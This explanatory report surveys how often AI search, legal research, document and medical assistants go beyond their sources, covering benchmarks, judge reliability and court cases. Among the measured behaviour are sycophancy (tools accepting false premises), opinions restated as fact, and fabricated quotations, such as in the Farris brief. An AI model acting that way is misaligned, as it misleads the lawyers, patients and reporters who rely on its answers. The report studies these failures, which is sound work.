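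Across the two comparisons, a person and the judge disagreed 14 times, and the judge gave the lower grade every time. The judge found full support in 30 of the 70 pairs (43%), the first person in 34 (49%) and the second in 36 (51%). The researchers picked the pairs to include a set number from each of the judge's grades, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models in the study succeed.

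A model judge's instructions can make it stricter than people are. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) studied AI search tools that handle more than text. Two people labelled 49 claims and agreed on 87.8% of them, and the study then compared several model judges with larger human-labelled samples. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one of the people had accepted. The paper attributes this to the "overstated claims" category in the instructions, which the model applied to borderline cases. In a sample of about 100 claims, 12 such verdicts can raise the unsupported rate by up to 12 percentage points.

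High agreement in a sample like this can conceal a large error in practice. The study's samples were about half supported and half unsupported claims. In one of them, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human grader on 95.0% of 101 claims. It missed none of the 46 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 5 of the 55 supported ones, which is a false alarm rate of 9%. Now apply the same judge to a system whose claims are unsupported only 2% of the time. It would report

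0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.09 = 0.108

or about 11%, more than five times the true rate. The false alarm rate might be different on easier claims, but the problem is general: when real errors are rare, most of a judge's alarms can be false.

Human labels also have gaps. RAGTruth is a widely used collection of AI answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. Yu and colleagues report that two of them rechecked its test portion and found 1.68 times more hallucination cases than the original labels. They also describe an earlier recheck of 408 of the answers, in which the number of marked stretches of text rose from 86 to 865. The original annotators seem to have overlooked many errors, though some of the increase may come from stricter rules about what to mark. A judge that correctly flagged those errors would have scored badly against the original labels.

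### FACTS Grounding

The FACTS Grounding test measures whether a model can write a long answer from a document without adding anything. Google DeepMind (2024) released the first version in December 2024 with 1,719 examples, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first ranking with 83.6%. That ranking is out of date because both the models and the judges have changed.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which appeared in December 2025 and keeps the original prompts. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that the document can satisfy, and an instruction such as "Do not use any external knowledge or resources." The documents come from the web and cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. Hired raters wrote the requests, which include questions, summaries and rewriting tasks, and avoided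 any that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning.

Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade each response as a whole. A response passes only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The judges also disqualify evasive responses. For example, a model fails if it is asked why revenue fell in the third quarter and replies "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", even though no document would contradict that. The final score is the average of the two judges' scores.

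The table gives scores from December 2025, most with a margin of error of about two points. The last column is from a separate FACTS test in which the same models answer factual questions using only what they learned in training.

| Model | Keeping to a document | Answering from trained-in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
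| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Newer models were not always better at keeping to a document. On that task, Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite scoring well above it on trained-in knowledge, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. So an operator cannot assume that a more knowledgeable model will keep to its sources better. By March 2026, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, had taken the lead with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows AI rankings.

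The 69% score is a rate per answer, so even a low error rate per claim could produce it. If a typical response made 15 claims and errors were independent, the error rate per claim would be about 2.4%. The judges are another reason to interpret the score cautiously. Cheng and colleagues compared several candidate judges with human ratings of 320 responses and published the precision and completeness of each judge's verdicts. Those figures imply that the human raters passed 252 responses and failed 68.

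| Grader | Used in | Bad responses it failed, of 68 | Good responses it failed, of 252 | Share of all responses it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 68 | 0 | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First version | 10 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | First version | 20 | 29 | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First version | 19 | 54 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second version | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | Second version | 46 | 69 | 64% |

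The judges in the first version missed most of the bad responses. Their averaged verdicts give these 320 responses a score of 86%, compared with 70% from the new judges and 79% from people. Changing the judges can thus lower a score by 16 points even when the answers stay the same. Published scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same prompts differ by a similar amount. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects results, lists a June 2025 preview of the model at 87.8%, apparently under the first judges, while the December paper reports 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

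The new judges are better at finding errors, but on average they also failed 22% of the responses that people had passed. Their error rates cannot be the same everywhere. If they were, a model that never added anything would score only 78%, which the leaders are already close to, and no model could score below 42%. o3 did score below 42%, perhaps partly because the judges disqualified some of its answers as evasive. The ranking is therefore more useful than the percentages, though it may be biased. Cheng and colleagues use two judges because models tend to favour their own output, but both judges belong to model families that are being tested, and neither is from the Claude or Grok family.

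The test gives the model the right document, so it doesn't cover search or any error that begins with a bad passage. It also can't penalise an outdated source. Given the old memo and the question about leave, a model that answered "12 weeks" would pass. The requests come from people hired to write questions about a document in front of them, whereas an employee at a help desk doesn't know what the handbook contains and may ask about something it never mentions.

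### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, ranks models on a narrower task, in which the model must summarise one article using only what the article contains. The original ranking used 1,000 articles, and as models improved, the best became hard to tell apart. In November 2025 the company replaced those articles with more than 7,700 new ones, which it keeps private. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and range from news stories to a technical manual for an electronic device, with subjects including law, medicine and finance.

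The grader is HHEM, Vectara's own program for checking whether a source text supports a statement. HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Like FACTS Grounding, this measure counts whole texts, so a summary with one invented date can count the same as a summary with ten. Under the prompt, the model must not infer anything, a stricter rule than that of Rashkin and colleagues, who accept simple inferences from a passage.

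In the first results on the new articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, released that same month, scored 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for long articles than short ones, and for complex texts than simple ones. Summary length may also affect the comparison between models. Summaries can be up to a fifth as long as the article, and a model that uses the full allowance makes more claims, any of which could cause the summary to fail. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries, so readers can take this into account.

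Refusals also complicate the ranking, because the hallucination rate leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise. Suppose one model summarises 1,000 articles and makes errors in 80, a rate of 8%. A second model would make the same errors, but it declines the 50 hardest articles, including 30 of those 80. Its rate is 50 out of 950, or 5.3%, although its summaries are no better. Vectara therefore publishes an answer rate next to the hallucination rate and limited its chart of the 25 best models to those that answered at least 95% of the time, a threshold the second model would just meet.

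Vectara has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations. The figures may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them because the articles are private. The task is also less like a restricted question answering system than the FACTS Grounding task is, because there is no question, so the model never has to find the relevant sentence or recognise that there isn't one. As with FACTS Grounding, there is no search, an outdated article counts as a valid source, and no real user is involved.

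FaithJudge, a project hosted by Vectara, builds its grader differently, by showing a judge examples that people have already annotated. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives its ranking, with hallucination rates of 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.94% for GPT-4.1 and 15.85% for GPT-4o. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 25.8% of the time and GPT-4.1 failed 54.4%. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because the documents, tasks and graders differ and the FACTS failures include evasive answers, but a model's hallucination rate means very little without the name of the test.

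### A question the document cannot answer

The most recent scores come from *HALC-Bench*, an August 2026 test by Dilmegani, an industry analyst. *HALC-Bench* gives models very long texts and asks 204 questions about figures that the texts do not contain. The model should not invent evidence for the missing figure.

| Model | Accuracy, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (run as an agent) | 100% |
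| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by about three questions, too few to rank one above the other. Claude Fable 5 ran as an agent, so its result is not directly comparable with the rest. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is more informative. Claude Opus 4.8 failed almost one question in five on a task that resembles the employee's question about full pay.

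These scores are much higher than those on FACTS Grounding, but the two tests reward different behaviour. On FACTS Grounding, a long answer fails if it contains a single unsupported detail, and an answer also fails if it says too little. When a question asks for a missing figure, the right response is to decline to answer, so a model that refused every question would get full marks on a test made up only of such questions.

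## How often do legal research tools get the law wrong?

In the best-known independent test, from spring 2024, legal research tools made false statements or cited sources that did not support their claims on 17% to 33% of questions. Newer products have since replaced those tested, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on them. Later studies score answers differently, so they cannot show how far the error rate has fallen.

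Unlike the models in FACTS Grounding, a legal research tool has to find the right cases and statutes in a large database, and a case it quotes accurately may no longer be the law.

### The Stanford and Yale study

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three restricted systems. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, searches that company's cases, statutes, rules and commentary. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, searches similar material in the Westlaw database. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only practice guides that the company's lawyers write. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, a general model, without giving it any documents.

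The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered the list publicly on 22 March 2024, before running the test, so they could not choose questions based on which ones the tools got wrong. They tested Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 over the following month, and the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May.

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A practice question for the bar exam |
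| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Does federal disability law, as one regional appeals court applies it, require employers to accommodate a difficult commute? |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case? |

People with legal training graded every answer by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single false statement made an answer incorrect, but an accurate but incomplete answer counted as correct. They then checked the citations in the correct answers. An answer was grounded if its key statements cited relevant legal sources, ungrounded if they cited nothing, and misgrounded if they cited a source that did not support them or did not apply.

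| Answer | Code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| "I'm sorry, but I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

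This definition of grounding is stricter than the definitions used in most tests of language models. Magesh and colleagues count even a faithful summary of an overruled case as a hallucination, because a lawyer needs to know current law.

To check the grading, a fourth person graded 48 of the answers using only the written criteria, without seeing the first grades. The two sets of grades matched on 41 answers (85.4%), giving a kappa of 0.77, which is good agreement for a task that involves reading case law.

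### Results, and what the refusals hide

The first three columns of the table give the study's results. The last column gives the share of answers that were hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers.

| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
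| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer to only 38 questions in every 100, and about 17 of those 38 answers were hallucinated. A lawyer who received a complete answer from it therefore ran about the same risk of a hallucination as one who received a complete answer from the Westlaw tool, and more than twice the risk of one using Lexis+ AI. Its hallucination rate across all questions, the usual measure, was about the same as that of Lexis+ AI and half that of the Westlaw tool because it answered so few questions. It probably answered so few because practice guides do not cover most of what the researchers asked.

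The last column leaves out incomplete answers, but some of these were correct statements without a citation, which could still help a lawyer. The questions that Ask Practical Law AI answered may also have been easier or harder than the rest. It answered only 38% of the 202 questions, or about 77, so its 45% rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The headline rates in the previous column have a margin of five to six points, which is small enough to separate the Westlaw tool from Lexis+ AI.

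Part of that difference comes from the length of the answers. Excluding refusals, Westlaw's averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If errors occurred independently and at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI answers as long as Westlaw's would have contained a hallucination about 26% of the time instead of 17%. By this rough calculation, length explains about half of the gap.

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*. The legal tools did better, which suggests that retrieval helps. But the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" and to cite case law, which may have led it to guess when it would otherwise have declined to answer. They also found that when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

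The tools hallucinated in all four categories of question, slightly more often when the question concerned a particular place or time and they had to determine which law applied. They were most accurate on questions with false premises, though the graders also accepted refusals that mentioned finding no relevant sources. Lexis+ AI sometimes did better by correcting the premise. When asked about a six-year time limit for a type of retaliation claim, it explained the mistake and cited the statute that Congress had since amended.

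### A fictional judge and a reversed holding

A legal research tool can give a real citation with a false answer. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke* with a working citation and began to describe the dispute. The case exists, but a different judge wrote the opinion, and courts had rarely cited it.

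The researchers suggest that the search caused this error. The plaintiff is named William Luther, and the word "judge" appears nine times in the order, which is about 900 words long, so the order's vector was probably close to the vector for a question about Judge Luther Wilgarten. The search returned the order as the nearest match, and the language model treated it as an answer to the question.

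The second error came from the Westlaw tool and concerned *Robers v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court case about loan fraud. The tool's answer cited *Robers* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral, the property that secured a fraudulent loan, has gotten back part of the loan money. The Court held the opposite, reading the restitution statute's reference to returned property as meaning the money the banks lost and not the collateral.

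A lawyer would have to read the opinion to discover this mistake, because the case is real, concerns the right subject, and comes from the highest court. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, which anyone can catch by searching for them in a database.

Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on vehicle searches as still valid and cited the case that had overturned it. It also described a Missouri law against camping on state land, citing the decision that struck the law down. The Westlaw tool generated a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

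### What caused the errors

The three tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and infer what had probably gone wrong. They sorted the causes into four groups:

- Poor retrieval means that the search missed the most relevant sources. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a different legal term.
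- Inapplicable authority means that the tool used a source from the wrong court, place, statute or period. One question about bankruptcy deadlines got an answer about tax court deadlines.
- A reasoning error means that the model misread a source that was often relevant. The Westlaw tool credited a court with recognising players' rights to digital property in the game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the company being sued.
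- Sycophancy means that the model went along with a mistake in the question.

The first figure in each cell is the share of that tool's hallucinated answers with that cause. The second is the first multiplied by the tool's hallucination rate, which gives the share of all 202 questions. A hallucination could have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
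|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% / 8% | 20% / 7% | 34% / 6% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% / 6% | 23% / 8% | 34% / 6% |
| Reasoning error | 28% / 5% | 61% / 20% | 49% / 8% |
| Sycophancy | 6% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 1% |

The second set of figures shows that poor retrieval affected all three tools about equally, on 6% to 8% of questions, although the first set suggests that Lexis+ AI had the worst search and Westlaw the best. Westlaw's extra errors were almost all reasoning errors, which contributed to a wrong answer on one question in five. Better search would have fixed only a minority of Westlaw's failures.

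These are informed guesses, because the researchers could see which documents a tool retrieved but not which passages the model received. If the passage from a relevant case left out the key sentence, an apparent reasoning error might have been a retrieval error.

### "Hallucination-free"

Before the study, vendors had advertised that their tools eliminated or nearly eliminated hallucinations. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LexisNexis made the strongest claim. In *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, Wellen promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", though she added that the promise was "not perfection".

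LexisNexis explained the important word, "linked", in a statement that appears in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). It said that a user can follow a hyperlink to the cited document, and that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation. Like Anthropic's guarantee of valid pointers, a link does not show that the document supports the answer, so the citation for Judge Wilgarten would pass the link check.

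Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool would be hallucination-free under this definition if it responded to every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case. Under their own definition, the same tool would hallucinate almost every time.

Dahn (2024), who runs product management for Westlaw at Thomson Reuters, came to a similar view. Dahn argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications, while customers care at least as much about real cases that are wrong for the question. Dahn preferred the term "errors".

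The advertising has since become more careful. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compared archived web pages with current ones and found that LexisNexis had changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of Wellen's article. By then, at least one lawyer had relied on the original wording. He quoted it to a court to explain his faulty citations, and the court fined him $3,500.

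### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include the Westlaw tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The company then complained that the researchers had tested the wrong product, since it had not designed Ask Practical Law AI for researching cases and statutes. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) agreed that the comparison with Lexis+ AI was unfair. Thomson Reuters provided access to the Westlaw tool, which had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

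Dahn replied for Thomson Reuters that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. He suggested that the study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask. LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data showed a much lower hallucination rate, and that a new version released in late April had addressed many of the problems. Neither reply included the questions or the grades, so outsiders could not check the figures. LexisNexis still used the study in its marketing, advertising that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI.

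Thomson Reuters's 90% and the study's 42% may be closer than they look. Magesh and colleagues called an answer accurate only if it was correct, complete enough to count as a response, and properly cited. If Thomson Reuters graded incomplete answers leniently, the fairer comparison is with the 67% of Westlaw answers that contained no hallucination. Harder questions in the study could plausibly explain the remaining 23-point gap.

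The researchers largely agree with Dahn on this point. They deliberately chose difficult questions, because lawyers need research most when the law is unsettled, and they state that their rate is not an estimate for everyday use. They wanted to find out whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, and 202 questions were enough to show that it had not. They list other limitations, including that the tools changed even during the study, that the sample was small, and that an answer citing an overruled case may still be a useful place to start. They thought the tools could be valuable as a first step in research.

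Dahn considers a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer a low risk, because a researcher who reads the cited case will notice it, but Magesh and colleagues consider the same error dangerous because noticing it takes so much work. Both positions depend on whether lawyers read the cases. Dahn wrote that even with an error rate of 1%, lawyers would have to check every answer. Customers had by then asked the Westlaw tool more than 1.5 million questions, so if the company's 90% accuracy figure applied to all of them, about 150,000 answers were inaccurate.

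### The Vals report of October 2025

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports more favourable results for newer tools. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, collected 200 research questions from large US law firms and later dropped one because of an error. In July 2025 it put the questions to three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers supplied by a law firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

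| | Accuracy | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist legal products | 79% to 81% | 76% on average |
| ChatGPT | 80% | 70% |
| Lawyers without AI | 71% | Below all the AI products |

These accuracy figures for individual products and for the lawyers come from LawSites. Access to legal databases seems to have helped the legal products find better sources, but their answers were no more accurate than ChatGPT's. But ChatGPT had better sources in the one category that required very recent information, because it could search the open web.

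The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which lost marks for leaving out points in the model answer, but they got fewer zeros than the AI products. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that covered more than one jurisdiction than on the others, and ChatGPT was the only participant whose average did not drop.

The two studies treat the same answers differently, so their scores are not comparable and do not show that accuracy has roughly doubled since the Westlaw tool's 42%.

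| Answer | Magesh and colleagues | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right conclusion with a minor factual error | Hallucinated | 2 of 3 points for accuracy |
| Right answer citing superseded law | Hallucinated | Up to 2 of 3 points for sources, no effect on accuracy |
| Right answer with no citation | Incomplete | No points for sources, no effect on accuracy |
| No answer | Incomplete | No points |

Partial credit also makes it impossible to work out how many answers contained errors. An average accuracy of 80% is 2.4 points out of 3. The average would be 2.4 if 80 answers in 100 got full marks and 20 got nothing, or if 40 got full marks and 60 got two points each. LLRX concludes from these scores that about one answer in five contains errors, but the true share could be much higher.

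The questions also differed. Vals AI asked law firms for typical questions and told the tools which jurisdiction to search, which removed one source of error. It tested only products whose makers had agreed, and let makers withdraw their products before publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex, another large legal publisher, withdrew its product. The report therefore shows that some legal tools performed well in July 2025, but it does not cover the successors to the tools in the 2024 study. Vals AI had tested CoCounsel for an earlier report that year, but on tasks such as summarising documents and extracting data.

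### Tests of the larger vendors in 2026

LexisNexis introduced its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal that August. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested one function of Protégé and a comparable Westlaw tool, both of which survey how the law differs between US states. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance and took the correct answers from a compilation by lawyers at the US Department of Labor.

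| Tool | Accuracy | Precision: share of "yes" answers that were right | Recall: share of true "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI Jurisdictional Surveys | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI (Protégé) | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA, the researchers' own tool | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Both commercial tools did poorly, since tossing a coin would get about 50% of yes-or-no questions right, but they erred in opposite ways. The Westlaw tool found most of the laws that existed but also reported many that did not. For example, it correctly found that Alabama may recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, but wrongly said the same of Alaska, citing unrelated sections of the law. Protégé correctly left Alaska off its list but also missed Alabama. A lawyer could discover Westlaw's mistake by reading the cited sections, whereas Protégé's omission left no citation to check.

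The true accuracy of the commercial tools may be higher than these figures. When Afane and colleagues examined STARA's apparent errors, they found that the government lawyers had missed some laws, and correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. They did not make the same corrections for the other two tools, so some of the results counted as Westlaw's false alarms may have been correct. Westlaw also limits questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to give it less background than the other tools. Members of the research team had also helped build STARA, which they were comparing with commercial products.

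A fifty-state survey is an unusually demanding task, so these results do not show how often Protégé gets ordinary questions wrong. No independent error rate appears to exist for CoCounsel's answers to research questions either. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that studies of legal AI appear slowly, measure different tasks, and each describe particular tools at one point in time. The most detailed public evidence of CoCounsel's failures comes from a court.

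### United States v. Farris

On 3 April 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit published *United States v. Farris*, an opinion about a lawyer's use of CoCounsel. The lawyer represented John Farris, who was appealing against a longer sentence for having a leading role in drug trafficking. According to the opinion, the judges first became suspicious because the file containing the main brief was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

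They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources the brief cited, all of which were real, or in any other authority they could find. For example, the brief quoted *United States v. Washington* as holding that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient". It also said that the court had reversed a sentence increase like Farris's, when the court had upheld it. In a second case, *United States v. Anthony*, the court did overturn an increase, but because of how the lower court had counted participants. The defendant had admitted to being a supervisor, the role that the brief claimed nobody had shown.

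The lawyer said a staff member had uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft, and that he had then worked on the draft for six hours. He accepted that AI had generated the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred the matter for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

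The fault is hard to diagnose because the opinion does not establish whether CoCounsel searched Westlaw's cases while drafting or relied on the uploaded files and what it learned in training. Constrained decoding would have blocked all three false quotations if it had been applied to every quotation in the draft, but it would not have blocked the claim that *Washington* reversed the increase.

The case also bears on Dahn's argument that ordinary research practice will catch most errors. Opening *Washington* would have revealed both the false quotation and the reversed result, but a lawyer with 40 years' experience did not open it. The Sixth Circuit cited the study by Magesh and colleagues when it warned that lawyers must understand the risks of AI even when it comes from a trusted legal publisher.

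One case cannot show how often this happens, but others have reported similar problems. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described asking the Westlaw and Lexis assistants about topics such as the insanity defence in Missouri. The answers sounded reasonable, but the cited cases often did not support them. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

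Demir also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including 1,264 from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. The tracker covers general chatbots as well as legal tools and includes only errors that came to light in court, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate for any product. A misused real case is harder to spot than an invented one, which suggests that the 42% figure is too low.

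## How often do document assistants, medical tools and public service chatbots go beyond their sources?

In a small test from July 2025, 2 of 15 answers from Google's NotebookLM contained at least one statement that the uploaded documents did not support. Counts of unsupported answers are rare outside law. Most published figures for medical assistants and public service chatbots give the share of answers that were right, and an answer can be wrong or incomplete without going beyond its sources.

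### Three assistants and 300 documents about TikTok

Reporters on a long-running story often have more documents than they can read. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, recreated this situation with 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They put each of five questions to the tools with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded. The broadest question asked for the main arguments for a ban, and the narrowest asked for those arguments from one court case, with specific testimony and page numbers.

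NotebookLM, since renamed Gemini Notebook, retrieves passages and cites them. ChatGPT also retrieves from uploaded files, but it accepted only 100 documents, so it gave 10 answers instead of 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the documents in its prompt, about 923,000 tokens for the full set, and did not search them. One of the researchers then checked every answer sentence by sentence.

| Tool | Tested | Answers with a hallucination | 95% interval |
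|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | July 2025 | 2 of 15 (13%) | 2% to 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 16% to 68% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | August 2025 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12% to 74% |

The paper's results section swaps the counts for Gemini and ChatGPT, but its description of the method shows which tool gave 10 answers. The swap does not affect the percentages.

The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the range of true error rates that fit each result reasonably well. If a tool's true error rate is p, the chance that 15 answers include at most two bad ones is

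(1 − p)¹⁵ + 15p(1 − p)¹⁴ + 105p²(1 − p)¹³

A tool that failed 40% of the time would do as well as NotebookLM did in only 2.7% of such tests. A tool that failed 2% of the time would produce two or more bad answers in about 3.5% of them. The usual cut-off of 2.5% at each end therefore gives an interval of about 2% to 40% for NotebookLM's true failure rate.

The difference between the tools could also be due to chance. NotebookLM and Gemini together gave 30 answers, eight of them bad. If chance alone had divided those eight between the two tools, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur about one time in five.

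These calculations treat the answers as independent, but each tool answered the same five questions two or three times. Gemini and ChatGPT both hallucinated when asked to compare the Supreme Court's ruling with a *Washington Post* article, no matter how many documents they had, and this question produced five of their ten bad answers. Five different questions might have produced quite different rates. Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional, not precise error rates.

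The study is more informative about the type of error. The bad answers contained about 36 hallucinations in total, typically several each. A few were fabricated quotations and one was a wrongly expanded acronym, but in most the tool misread what kind of statement a source was making. It commonly presented opinions as facts, a pattern the researchers call attribution drift. For example, it stated a senator's view of TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as fact, and it asserted as its own a worry that a newspaper had quoted.

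Under Rashkin and colleagues' "according to" test, an answer goes beyond its source if it presents a reported opinion as fact. "According to the hearing transcript, a senator considers TikTok dangerous" is acceptable, but "According to the hearing transcript, TikTok is dangerous" is not, because the transcript only records that somebody said so. A reporter who checks the second claim by searching the transcript for "dangerous" will find the word and could easily miss the difference.

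In the other common pattern, the tool described a document in a way the text didn't support. It might add that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a court filing was "intended for legal practitioners". Such remarks are often plausible and may be true, but they still count as hallucinations, as does the claim about full pay in the leave example.

Hagar and colleagues rated half of the hallucinations as moderate, meaning false but plausible, 14% as alarming, and the rest as mild. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented a TikTok ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, though nothing in the document it cited supports this. An editor who doesn't mind mild errors, such as a stray remark about a document's intended audience, would count fewer bad answers than the study did.

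Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's better result to its retrieval and citations. But they acknowledge that they compared whole products, each with its own model and way of handling documents, so the test cannot show which part made the difference.

### Medical assistants

A medical answer can be harmful even when its source supports every statement in it, and some unsupported statements are harmless. Suppose a guideline gives a standard dose of a drug and a lower dose for patients with kidney disease. An assistant that adds "specialists have widely welcomed this guideline" has gone beyond its source, but the addition will not harm patients. If a doctor asks about a patient with kidney disease and the assistant gives only the standard dose, the answer comes entirely from the guideline, but the patient may receive too much.

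No independent test appears to have counted how often commercial medical assistants make unsupported statements. The largest recent comparisons measure whether their answers are right or useful. In one, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, a team at NYU Langone Health compared two medical assistants, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature.

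The first part of the study used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, according to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*. OpenEvidence answered 89.6% correctly and UpToDate Expert AI 88.4%. All three general models did better, led by Gemini at 97.4%. The second part used HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations. The two clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3% on it, and the general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

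Neither part tests whether a system keeps to its specified sources. A system gets the mark for an exam question whether it found the answer in a reference article or recalled it from training. A tool that kept to its articles, as its operator promised, would lose marks on questions the articles didn't cover. HealthBench also rewards completeness and clear communication, so a score of 61% doesn't mean that 39% of the answers were false.

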